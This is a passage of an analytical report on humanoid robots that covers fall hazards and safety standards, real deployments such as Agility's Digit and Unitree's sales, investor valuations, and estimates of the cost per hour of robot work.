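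Hurst argues that legs also have a safety advantage. After a push, a legged robot can catch itself by quickly moving a foot to a new place, which wheels can't do as fast. He also says that a robot that is narrow enough for a hallway and can reach up high has to balance. That applies to wheeled robots too, so a wheeled humanoid stays upright when its power is cut only if its base is wide and heavy enough to stand without help, and such a base takes up more floor. Holson would accept that trade-off, and favours "centaur" robots, with a head and arms on a wheeled base, as the quickest route to safety.

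### How the danger grows with size

Brooks and many others have felt safe standing next to small humanoids, but he warns against assuming that a full-size one is only slightly more dangerous. If a robot doubles in height and keeps the same proportions and materials, its mass increases eightfold (2³). Brooks says its energy also increases eightfold, or somewhat more because a larger robot needs proportionally thicker legs.

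For a fall, eight is too low even without thicker legs. Eightfold mass means eight times the force at the same acceleration, but the taller robot also falls twice as far. The energy released is

$$E = mgh \;\propto\; s^3 \times s = s^4$$

where *m* is the mass, *h* is how far the centre of mass falls and *s* is the increase in size. Doubling the height therefore multiplies the energy by sixteen. The table applies this to a hypothetical robot whose mass is centred halfway up and falls all the way to the floor.

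| Height | Mass | Increase in mass | Energy of a fall | Increase in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 9 kg | – | 40 joules | – |
| 1.35 m | 30 kg | 3.4 times | 201 joules | 5.1 times |
| 1.8 m | 72 kg | 8 times | 636 joules | 16 times |

Engineers can reduce the energy of a fall by making large robots lighter. The hydraulic Atlas went from 150 kilograms in 2013 to 82 in 2016, which would cut that energy by about 45% for the same drop. Speed limits help much less. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to the newspaper Beijing Daily in *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Walking at that speed gives the 72-kilogram robot only 9 joules of energy, about one-seventieth of what it would release in a fall. The limit makes a collision gentler and gives people more time to move, but a robot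 can fall just as hard while standing still.

A robot can also lower itself before it falls. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling halves the height of the robot's centre of mass, it also halves the energy a fall would release, and resting on its knees and shins gives the robot a wider base. But the robot must notice the person in time, and someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 3 metres in about two seconds. Kneeling also takes power, so a robot that suddenly lost all power would need some kind of backup.

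Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from any full-size walking robot. He was much too close to one of Agility's Digits when it fell some years ago, and he hasn't gone near a walking one since. He notes that even in the companies' own videos, people rarely stand close to a walking humanoid without a large table in between.

### Safety standards

Factories usually buy machines that meet published safety standards, but the existing standards don't fit a robot that can fall over. According to a proposal to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that actively balance, the standard for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover robots in industrial settings.

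The proposed replacement, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that actively balance, whether on legs, wheels or anything else, with any number of arms. ISO's working draft, *Robotics — Part 1*, dates from June 2025. A year later it had become a committee draft, titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, and experts were still reviewing it. A committee draft normally goes through a wider vote before publication. The standard will cover only industrial environments, so it won't settle what a humanoid must do to be safe in a shop or a home.

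Other standards measure how well a robot works. Jin (2026), in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, reported on the first international standard for walking robots, which requires tests of their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The Chinese standards require a robot to succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up rigid objects with one arm, and 85% with soft or fragile ones. Such tests will help buyers compare robots, but a robot that passes them can still be dangerous to stand beside.

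*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Far fewer dealt with standards, which lagged behind the technology.

### Agility's timetable

For now, companies can keep the robot in a work cell, where a fence or other barrier separates it from people. Agility's representative, replying to Brooks, said that this method is accepted throughout robotics and that regulators therefore have no reason to treat humanoids differently in the short term. The representative gave a timeline of 24 months for Agility to develop a robot that could safely leave its cell and work around people in industry, and called this "a conservative timeline". Brooks answered that all future timelines are conservative until they are not. He added that approval is hard to get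 even for wheeled robots, which are inherently safer.

The exchange took place in autumn 2025, so the 24 months end in autumn 2027. In October 2026, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* that robots seemed to be getting close to working freely among people. Hurst's August article gave no date. He wrote that safety depends on seeing people and making sensible choices, but also on motors that reliably apply only safe forces, even when a component fails. Agility could meet its engineering deadline and still have to wait for a standard to be finished or for customers' safety departments to approve its robots.

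Holson suspects the industry has another plan, to make humanoids so valuable that society accepts the danger, as it does with cars. That would take much longer than two years, because the industry would first have to prove the robots' value.

### What a fence does to the case for humanoids

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, state the usual case, that humanoids can do general-purpose work in human spaces "without extensive retrofitting". A fence is a retrofit, and it also takes space away from people. If a robot stays in one spot and the fence is 3 metres away on every side, it encloses about 28 square metres. If the robot walks back and forth along a 10-metre route, the area is

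$$A = \pi r^2 + 2rL = \pi(3)^2 + 2(3)(10) \approx 88 \text{ square metres}$$

where *r* is the distance to the fence and *L* is the length of the route. A strong barrier can stand much closer, as the Plexiglas around Schaeffler's Digit shows, but then the owner has to design and pay for it.

A humanoid that works inside a safety fence keeps some of the advantage of a general-purpose body. It can still use machines, shelves and handles made for people, and its owner can still retrain it. It can take over a job that would otherwise require a custom machine, as long as nobody needs to be inside the fence while it works.

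If a robot has to be fenced in, its owner loses much of the ability to move it around. In the earlier break-even example, with two machines per task, a general-purpose robot paid for itself after about 2,860 tasks. If fencing and safety approval added $50,000 to the cost of adapting it to each task, it would need about 3,330. The special machine's price already included its guards, so this extra cost reduces the humanoid's saving. Sharing one robot between two tasks at different times of day had lowered the break-even point to about 2,220 tasks, but a fenced robot can be shared only if both jobs are inside the fence or if someone moves it safely between two cells.

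Fencing also weakens the case for legs. Legs are most useful on stairs, in old buildings and in cramped spaces, which are the hardest places to fence. A fenced cell on a flat floor suits wheels or a fixed pair of arms. Brooks asks why anyone who has to keep people out wouldn't build a special-purpose machine and turn off the lights. That question is hard to answer for any job that will last for years.

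Homes have no room for a fence. A robot that helps an elderly person out of bed has to touch them and take some of their weight. Hurst therefore expects humanoids to move from back rooms to public spaces, and to enter homes only after they have a long safety record and families can trust them around children and pets. Figure, which designed its latest robot for the home, is trying to put humanoids there much sooner.

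## What humanoid robots are doing for paying customers

Only a small minority of the humanoids sold earn money from physical work, and most of those are in the kind of back room Hurst describes. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and that the number actually working is in the low thousands. He told Bloomberg that people bought most of the others for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). So we can't learn much from sales without knowing why customers bought the robots.

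| Use | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Paid production work | Agility's Digit moving totes in a warehouse | The robot does one job well enough for someone to keep paying |
| Pilots | A humanoid packing parts in a car plant | A company thinks the robot might become useful |
| Research and education | Unitree's sales to laboratories | People want a body they can program |
| Entertainment and reception | Dances, displays and guided tours | The robot can walk, and is cheap enough to hire or show off |

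To test the general-purpose thesis fully, a customer would have to pay for a robot's work, then move the same robot to a different kind of work by changing only its software. Production work comes closest to this test, because the customer loses money if the robot does badly. Laboratories often change a robot's task, but no production depends on the result. Dancing and guided tours also use one body for several purposes, but they require very little work from its hands.

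### Where the robots go

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of them. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. The firm counted about 16,000 shipments in the third quarter, with service venues taking the largest share. In a review published in April, IDC (2026), another research firm, found an even smaller industrial share, with performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounting for more than 85% of deployments.

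Some customers buy humanoids to collect data for training robots. These sales depend on other people's belief that humanoids will be useful later.

TechNode (2026) seems to contradict these figures. It reported about 19,100 shipments for the same half-year, with industrial and commercial uses making up more than 70%. The two totals are fairly close, so most of the disagreement is probably about categories. "Commercial" covers both a robot that greets shoppers and one that a hire company rents out for a wedding. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC concluded after visiting suppliers that factories make up about half of Chinese demand, which is harder to explain. China Economic Net cited more than 40,000 Chinese shipments for the same six months, about twice either total. These counts differ too much to rely heavily on any one of them.

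These deployments are all small compared with the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025. The research firm Omdia put humanoid shipments that year at more than 13,000 (Fortune, 2026), and Counterpoint Research put installations at 16,000 (*Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*). Either figure works out to between two and three humanoids for every 100 industrial robots. If we count only the 4,000 humanoids that went into manufacturing and logistics in early 2026, and assume that industrial installations continued at the same pace, the ratio falls to a little over one in 100.

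The best-funded American companies account for very few of the humanoid robots shipped. In 2025, the Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

### Unitree's customers

Unitree has shown that a company can make money from humanoids. It filed for a listing in Shanghai in March 2026 and began trading in August. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Unitree earned a net profit of 105 million yuan ($15 million) on revenue of 1.2 billion yuan ($174 million) in the first nine months of 2025. Humanoids brought in 51.5% of that revenue, up from 1.9% in 2023. Revenue for all of 2025 was 1.71 billion yuan, up 335%, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026).

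Very little of Unitree's humanoid revenue came from factories. eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, citing the prospectus, reports that 73.6% came from research and education. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) adds that another 17.4% came from commercial uses such as demonstrations and displays. That leaves 9% for industry and anything else, or about 56 million yuan ($8 million) over the nine months, enough to buy roughly 330 robots at Unitree's average price. That $8 million is still more than four times what Agility earned from its entire business in 2025.

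Unitree is also good evidence for the argument from mass production. The average price of its humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, while its gross margin rose to nearly 60%. Live in the Future puts its 2025 shipments at about 5,500. Demand from laboratories and shows was therefore enough to bring the price down by 70% before many factories had bought humanoids.

It is less clear how far that market can sustain Unitree's growth. The company expected revenue in the first half of 2026 to be 36% to 45% higher than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), which is fast growth but far below the earlier 335%. Falling prices may explain part of the slowdown, since TechNode counts about 5,900 Unitree humanoids shipped in those six months, more than in the whole previous year.

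Unitree is now trying to move into physical work. Japan Airlines is testing robots based on the G1 at Tokyo's Haneda airport, where they load baggage and move cargo. China Daily reports that Unitree calls this the first commercial application of a Chinese humanoid at a major international aviation hub. But the trials run until 2028, so for now this is a pilot program.

### Agility's accounts

Agility's business is the opposite. It has very few robots, but they do real production work. Its finances became public because it merged with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a business. The SPAC filed Agility's accounts with the American securities regulator in September 2026. Agility's shares began trading in November, valuing the company at about $2.5 billion, and the deal raised about $465 million before expenses.

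According to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026), Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, or about $78 for every dollar of sales. It also used about $100 million in cash.

Much of that $1.8 million came from the company's existing investors. In *Agility Robotics*, Sankar (2026) finds from the notes to the accounts that one unnamed investor agreed to buy five robots for $1.05 million, nearly all of which Agility recorded as 2025 revenue. Sales to a second investor, which is also a supplier, brought related parties' share of the total to almost two-thirds. Unrelated customers paid about $650,000.

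Agility's long-term plan is to rent out robots for a recurring fee, known as robots-as-a-service. Rental income is still tiny. Agility reports it under deployment and professional services, a category that also includes training and software support. Revenue from the whole category fell from $244,375 in 2024 to $213,349 in 2025. Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month for its next robot, Digit 5, so the category's 2025 revenue is about what two of those robots would bring in over a year.

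Agility's total revenue in the first half of 2026 was only $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies, because it sold no robots. But if all of that came from services, services revenue was running at a rate more than 60% above 2025's. A robot sold for $210,000 brings in that revenue at once, while a rented one takes about two years to bring in as much, so a company that switches from selling to renting will look as if it is shrinking.

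Agility also reports that its robots had operated for more than 65,000 hours by May 2026. At the planned rent, a robot that ran two shifts a day, or about 330 hours a month, would cost a customer about $26 an hour. At that rate, 65,000 hours would have brought in $1.7 million. Agility's accounts show only about $630,000 in services revenue from the start of 2024 to June 2026. Some of the gap must come from robots that customers bought outright, hours worked before 2024 and cheaper early contracts. Still, the gap suggests that customers paid well below the planned price for many of those hours, or paid nothing.

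### One kind of job at several sites

Crowe writes that Agility has deployed Digit at nine customer sites. Demaitre (2026) is more careful, reporting "commitments across nine customer facilities" in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*. Some of the nine may have a contract but no working robot.

The best-documented site is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. There, Digit lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At a Toyota plant in Ontario, Digit unloads totes of car parts from the small tugger vehicles that supply the assembly line, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026). Schaeffler's Digits carry baskets of components to a washing machine.

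| Customer | Digit's job | Stage | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia | Totes from mobile robots to conveyors | Rented since 2024 | 3 |
| Schaeffler, United States | Baskets of parts from press to washer | In production | 3 according to Schaeffler, 8 according to Agility |
| Toyota, Ontario | Totes of parts from tugger vehicles | Rented after a pilot | 7 contracted, 3 being installed in April 2026 |
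| Mercado Libre, Texas | Warehouse work | Agreement signed | – |
| Amazon | Empty totes | Pilots finished | – |

Nexithon Technologies counts GXO's deployment as the only one that a customer has confirmed. That seems too strict, since Schaeffler has twice said publicly that three Digit robots work in its American plants. Still, the three customers with robots at work together have only 9 to 18 of them.

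Digit's work is a single task if we count by skill, since the robot picks up a standard container, carries it a short way and puts it down. It could also count as three tasks, because the containers and the equipment at each end differ. Agility's co-founder gave American senators a similar description in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (Shelton, 2026), saying that the customers' common theme was "repetitive material handling tasks". Demaitre also mentions machine tending and sorting, and loading a washer could count as tending a machine.

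The earlier break-even calculation should use the generous count, because it defined a task as any job that would otherwise need its own special machine. A robot with a single skill can replace several different machines if many sites need that skill in slightly different forms. This kind of generality is modest but commercially useful. Digit has gripper-like hands and birdlike legs, according to ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026), so its record is not evidence for human-like hands.

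Adapting Digit to new tasks has also been slow. Shelton said that before modern AI, a skilled engineer needed many months to develop a new application. He expects AI to make this much faster. Agility Robotics says it is still assessing further uses at Toyota, including some of the repetitive and tiring jobs on the production line.

### How much Digit gets done

GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at Flowery Branch. Neither GXO nor Digit's maker, Agility Robotics, has published how many robots did this or how many hours they took. *人形机器人的第一份公账，Agility Robotics上市前夜的深度解析* (2026), an article in the Chinese publication 钛媒体, estimates that the whole site averaged 196 totes a day over the roughly 510 days between the robots' start in mid-2024 and November 2025, when they passed 100,000. The article also estimates that a skilled worker handles dozens of totes an hour, so the robots together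 moved no more in a day than one person does in a shift.

The average includes weekends and the early months, when the robots were presumably slower. On a five-day week it would be about 275 totes a day. One worker could still move that many, and Agility's slides list three robots at the site, so the customer was getting very little work from each machine. Digit may not be the cause, because it can only unload as many totes as the mobile robots bring.

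Agility reports that Digit is about 98% accurate at this site "while on-task". At that rate, Digit would mishandle about four totes on an average day, which a nearby worker could easily deal with, but it would mishandle 40 if it moved 2,000 totes a day.

钛媒体 also estimates how much of the year each robot spends working. Dividing 65,000 hours by nine sites gives about 7,200 hours per site. If each site had three to five robots for one or two years, each robot worked between 720 and 2,400 hours a year, or 8% to 27% of the year. The number of robots and the length of time are both guesses, and the estimate is too low if some of the nine sites had no robots yet. A full-time worker on one shift, five days a week, works about 24% of the year, which is near the top of that range.

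Giving each robot a second job would fill some of its idle hours. 钛媒体 considers this the only way a humanoid can earn back its price when competing with specialised machines, which already work most of the day at busy sites. Digit's customers don't yet seem to give it a second job.

Agility hopes Digit 5 will change that. The planned jobs include loading and unloading pallets, tending machines and assembling kits of parts. The robot weighs 129 kilograms, can lift 22.7 kilograms, and has interchangeable hands and legs redesigned for picking things up from low positions. These features are sensible, but several of the new jobs depend on them, and strictly speaking Digit 5 would be general-purpose only across jobs that use the same hand. Owners of ordinary industrial arms already swap grippers for each job.

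### The order for 1,000 robots

Agility reports more than $300 million of committed orders for Digit 5, about 170 times its 2025 revenue. All of them come from one unnamed customer, a related party, which would rent 1,000 robots for three years each. That works out at $100,000 per robot per year, very close to the planned rent.

"Committed" is a strong word for this contract, which depends on Agility meeting milestones and providing agreed features and specifications. The customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares, as the robots go into service. Agility has to subtract the warrants' value from its reported revenue, which will therefore be somewhat less than the rent. By November, Agility had built only about ten Digit 5s. Under the schedule in the September filing, the first ones would reach customers at the end of 2026, but Agility has since moved early deliveries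 to the first half of 2027 and general sale to the end of that year or slightly later.

ION Analytics reports a warning that order books in this industry are often overstated, because orders aren't always backed by signed contracts and most customers can cancel at any time. Agility's order is under contract, and the company has disclosed the main conditions. But a related party may have reasons to order that an ordinary customer lacks, since a large order also supports the value of its own shares.

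According to 钛媒体's reading of the filing, another batch of the order is released each time the robots show they can perform a new use at the pace the two companies have agreed on for it. Agility may never deliver most of the 1,000 if Digit 5 can only carry totes. But learning one job after another at a pace the customer accepts would be better evidence for a general-purpose robot than anything Digit has done so far.

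### Trials in factories and warehouses

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model and described a proof of concept in which a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96% of the time. That is impressive for a learned controller in a working plant, and far better than most of the laboratory results for unfamiliar tasks.

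On a production line it would still cause a lot of trouble. In a shift with 1,000 picks, the expected number of failures is

$$1000 \times (1 - 0.96) = 40$$

or one every 12 minutes over eight hours. If each took a worker one minute to put right, that would be 40 minutes of someone's day, which might be acceptable. If each stopped the line for a minute, the plant would lose 8% of its output. Errors also add up when parts go into kits. With ten parts to a box and independent errors, only about 66% of boxes would be right first time. To get 99% of boxes right, the robot would need to succeed in 99.9% of picks, or fail one-fortieth as often.

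At least one trial seems to have come close to that standard. Nexithon Technologies reports that PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks on a seat-belt component in eight hours without an error, and cut the time per task from 18 seconds to 12.9. A robot that failed more than about once in 760 tasks would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. The comparison with Mercedes-Benz isn't quite fair, because repeating a single operation is easier than picking varied parts. But the trial suggests that humanoids can be reliable at narrow jobs, where they also compete most directly with specialised machines.

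Figure's best-known industrial job was similarly narrow. The company reported in November 2025 that its second robot had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts into a fixture for conventional robot arms to weld. People usually do this loading. Figure said the robot loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. This is useful evidence of endurance, but the robot did only one job.

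Tesla was further behind at the start of 2026. In January Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development, and that Tesla was not using it in its factories in any material way. A few days earlier, he had said at Davos that he expected to sell it to the public by the end of 2027.

GXO is running the broadest set of trials. It is testing robots from five humanoid makers, some on legs and some on wheels (Brady, 2026, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*). Its chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told Brady that he wants a robot strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick. He cares much more about hands than about running speed, and called a hand that can spread its fingers one of the year's great innovations.

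In November, GXO signed a letter of intent to rent up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from Apptronik over four years, starting in late 2027. 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) reports that the rental depends on the robots meeting agreed targets for productivity and safety. In warehouse tests that included assembling kits, Apollo reached 96% of human productivity. The 96% measures how much work Apollo did, so it can't be compared with the success rate at Mercedes-Benz.

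The companies have tried Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks at Apptronik's own test site. Doing that many tasks with one kind of body is much closer to the general-purpose idea than Digit's work at Flowery Branch. But the productivity figure covers only some of the tasks, and GXO hasn't yet had to depend on the results.

### A failed forecast or an early platform

These sales are very hard to reconcile with the boldest near-term claims, such as the venture capitalists' prediction to Brooks that humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. Agility was founded in 2015, and according to Shelton, its Digit became the first full-size humanoid on general sale in 2020. Six years later, Digit has one main skill, and perhaps a couple of dozen are in production. GXO, Agility's most important customer, has told investors that it has not yet earned a return on humanoids and expects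 to wait a couple more years for one.

Amazon's experience is also discouraging. It invested in Agility in 2022, tested Digit in its warehouses and knows more about warehouse robots than almost any other company. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility replied that the two had "completed multiple pilots" and that it looked forward to working with Amazon again on the next robot. TMTPost (钛媒体) suggests that Amazon has already redesigned its warehouses around machines, so a human-shaped robot has little advantage there. If so, humanoids should do better at companies that have automated less, and GXO is only partly such a company.

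The other reading is that this is much how an early platform looks. Customers have good reason to wait when a better model is a year away, and Agility's rental plan also delays revenue. More importantly, some customers who have tried the robots want more of them. Toyota rented Digits after its pilot. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that GXO will put them in two more warehouses from early 2027, starting with the current model. Agility also has three manufacturers in paid trial programmes, a 2027 pilot with the tractor maker AGCO and more than 30 prospective customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026).

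GXO has placed repeat orders for humanoids even though it isn't making money from them. 钛媒体 thinks it is paying to build up operating experience, data and safety procedures for when better robots arrive. Kelleher says the industry can't find enough workers and that a quarter of warehouse staff leave. Both are sensible reasons to experiment, but they make GXO's orders better evidence of what it expects from humanoids than of what it gets from them now.

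Slow revenue is strong evidence against claims about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about the next ten. Calling humanoids an early platform can explain away almost any result, but a platform should gain new uses even while sales are small. The two listed companies each fall short of that test in a different way. Thousands of Unitree's robots are with people who write software for them, but the company has little industrial work to show. Agility's few robots do industrial work, with hardly any variety in their tasks.

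The next year should help show which of the two readings is right. Agility's September filing included a scenario with about 800 Digit 5s at work in 2027, which now looks unlikely given the later release date. Missing that number might only mean that the factory was late. It would be more damaging if Agility delivered the robots on time and its largest customer still had no work for them except moving totes.

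## What the investment case assumes about cost, demand and returns

When Agility listed, investors valued it at about $2.5 billion, some 1,400 times its 2025 sales of $1.8 million. That valuation makes sense only if robots eventually cost less than human workers and customers want a very large number of them. Even then, competition could pass most of the benefit to customers and leave little for shareholders.

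### What investors have paid

A private company's valuation comes from the price of its newest shares. In September 2025, investors paid roughly $1 billion for about 2.6% of Figure, giving it a "post-money" valuation of about $39 billion, which includes the new cash. Nobody had to find buyers for the other 97% at that price, so the valuation reflects the views of the keenest investors.

| Company | Main product | Valuation | Latest round or deal |
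|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Legged humanoids | $39 billion | Over $1 billion, September 2025 |
| Skild AI | Robot models | $14 billion | $1.4 billion, January 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | Robot models | $11.5 billion | Raised earlier in 2026; in talks at about $20 billion |
| Agile Robots | Humanoids | $8.5 billion | $500 million, November 2026 |
| Neura Robotics | Humanoids and other robots | About $7 billion | Up to $1.4 billion, June 2026 |
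| 1X | Legged humanoids for homes | About $6 billion | Talks to sell a majority, August 2026 |
| Apptronik | Humanoids | Over $5.5 billion | $520 million, February 2026 |
| Genesis AI | The Eno robot | $3.5 billion | $500 million, November 2026 |
| Agility | Legged humanoids | About $2.5 billion | $465 million, November 2026 |
| Humanoid | Wheeled and legged humanoids | $1.35 billion | $152 million, July 2026 |

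These ten valuations add up to about $99 billion, without Tesla or any of the Chinese manufacturers.

Two of the three most valuable companies make models. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that Skild AI's revenue had reached a rate of more than $100 million a year by September, so its January valuation is up to 140 times that. An established robot business costs far less relative to its revenue. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed in 2025 to pay about $5.4 billion for the robotics division of the Swiss company ABB, or 2.3 times the division's revenue of $2.3 billion, according to 新质动能's *豪掷400亿元！孙正义惨亏割肉后，又“接盘”机器人了* (2026). Chinese regulators later blocked the purchase, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (2026).

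Not every humanoid maker's valuation is still rising. Nvidia was in talks in October 2026 to invest another $1 billion in Figure, according to The News International's *Nvidia eyes major investment in Figure AI robotics* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B*, puts Figure's valuation at $38 billion before the new money, almost the same as a year earlier. Apptronik's valuation has tripled since its first large round in 2025, to over $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026).

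1X told investors in 2025 that it wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Ma, Mascarenhas and Pau's *Humanoid Robot Developer 1X Targets $1 Billion in New Funding*. 智东西's *孙正义，盯上了人形机器人公司1X* (2026) reports that it raised less than half of the $1 billion. In August 2026, SoftBank was discussing buying a majority stake at a valuation of about $6 billion, according to The Information's *SoftBank in Talks to Buy Majority Stake in Humanoid Maker 1X*. That is below the valuation at which 1X last sold shares, but seven times its valuation in January 2025.

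Boston Dynamics has worked on humanoids for longer than any of the ten, yet it looks cheap beside them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, reports that Hyundai was paying $325 million for the 9.65% of the company it didn't already own. At that price the whole company is worth about $3.4 billion, less than a tenth of Figure's valuation. A small stake may sell at a discount when the majority owner is the obvious buyer, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

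### Investors who are also suppliers and customers

Nvidia invests in Figure, Agile Robots and Neura, and it sells the kind of chips robot makers need. Digit 5, for example, uses an Nvidia computer. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* that Figure, which had raised $1.9 billion in total, promised to spend $3.5 billion on computing from Nscale, a data-centre company. Nvidia owns shares in both companies and makes the chips Nscale will use. The first of those chips aren't due until late 2027, but Nscale was preparing to go public and could already count Figure's promise as contracted revenue.

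A supplier can afford to invest at a price that would be too high for other investors, because some of the money comes back as sales. As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot maker spends half of a supplier's investment on the supplier's chips, and the supplier keeps 70% of that as gross profit. The supplier gets back 35 cents of every dollar it invests, whether or not the robots succeed. This is why an investment from Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers, is weaker evidence that humanoids will succeed than the same amount from a pension fund.

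Several other backers have similar ties:

- Schaeffler invested in Humanoid and has signed a binding contract for 1,000 to 2,000 of its wheeled robots by 2032, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026).
- Bosch also invested in Humanoid, and will build its robots under contract.
- Mercedes-Benz backs Apptronik and has worked with it on the Apollo robot. Google backs Apptronik too, and has run its own robot models on Apollo.
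- Foxconn, which builds electronics for other companies, led the private share sale that accompanied Agility's listing.

Customers who invest have an advantage over ordinary investors because they can test the robots in their own plants. Schaeffler's order is a good sign for wheeled humanoids in particular. But Schaeffler makes bearings and may also hope to sell parts to the whole industry. It backs Neura as well.

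The listing gave Agility a wider group of shareholders, but most of the new money still came from private deals. Of the $465 million raised, $201 million came from the Foxconn-led sale, $100 million from a separate funding round and $164 million from SPAC shareholders who did not ask for their money back (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). The shares opened at $11.26, compared with $10 in the merger.

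### The cost of an hour's work

An employer who is choosing between a robot and a person needs the cost of the same amount of work from each. For a robot, the cost of one human-equivalent hour is

$$c = \frac{P/L + M + S}{H\,e}$$

where *P* is the robot's price, *L* is its life in years, *M* is yearly upkeep, *S* is the yearly cost of supervising it, *H* is the hours it works in a year and *e* is its output per hour relative to a person's.

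Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts three years, needs $15,000 of upkeep and $10,000 of supervision a year, and works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's pace. It costs $58,333 a year and does the work a person would do in 2,500 hours, which comes to about $23 per hour of human work. At 80% of a person's pace, the cost falls to about $15. Asplund puts the full cost of an American warehouse worker at $50,000 to $60,000 a year, or $25 to $30 an hour over 2,000 hours, so in this example even the slower robot is slightly cheaper.

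That result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below makes one change to the example.

| Change | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| None | $23 |
| Robot works at 80% of a person's pace | $15 |
| Robot costs $20,000 | $13 |
| Robot costs $200,000 | $37 |
| Robot lasts one year | $50 |
| Each site needs $50,000 of preparation | $30 |
| One supervisor for every four robots | $33 |
| Robot works 2,000 hours a year | $58 |

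The cost of supervision is easy to underestimate. Supervising one robot for 5,000 hours a year takes about two and a half full-time workers, or $137,500 at Asplund's wages. The $10,000 allowed in the example is enough only if each supervisor looks after about 14 robots at a time.

Working hours matter even more. The example's 5,000 hours a year is nearly 14 hours a day, every day. A robot that runs for three hours and then charges for one can work at most 4,680 hours a year at a site open 24 hours a day, five days a week. Better batteries would help, and Deutscher (2026), in *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*, reports a 20-hour battery life and a nine-minute recharge for Digit 5. But the customer must also have enough work to fill those hours. At 2,400 hours a year, the highest estimate for existing Digits, the cost would be about $49 an hour with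 the example's other inputs.

In the example, McKinsey's prototype costs of $150,000 to $500,000 would work out to $30 to $77 an hour, and its target of $20,000 to $50,000 would work out to $13 to $17, before the maker adds any profit. Unitree's humanoids already sold for an average of $25,000 in 2025, but very few of them do factory work, so their price is weak evidence of what an hour of production costs.

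Agility plans to rent out Digit 5 for $102,000 a year. If a customer uses the robot for 4,000 hours a year and pays its workers $27.50 an hour, Digit has to work at 93% of a person's pace for the customer to break even, and faster if the customer also pays for supervision. At 5,000 hours, 74% would be enough without supervision.

1X sells its home robot, NEO, for $20,000 or rents it out for $499 a month, according to 芯智能头条's *孙正义携60亿美元杀回人形机器人赛道*. When NEO can't do a job alone, a 1X employee can supervise or control it remotely. The rent brings in about $6,000 a year. If the robot lasts five years and we use its sale price to estimate its cost, $4,000 a year pays for the machine. The remaining $2,000 pays for about 80 hours of remote work at $25 an hour, or an hour and a half a week. NEO will therefore have to do most of the housework by itself for the rent to cover 1X's costs.

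### How much larger volumes can save

Manufacturing costs usually fall as a company gains experience. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of total production cuts the cost of a unit by the same percentage, ℓ:

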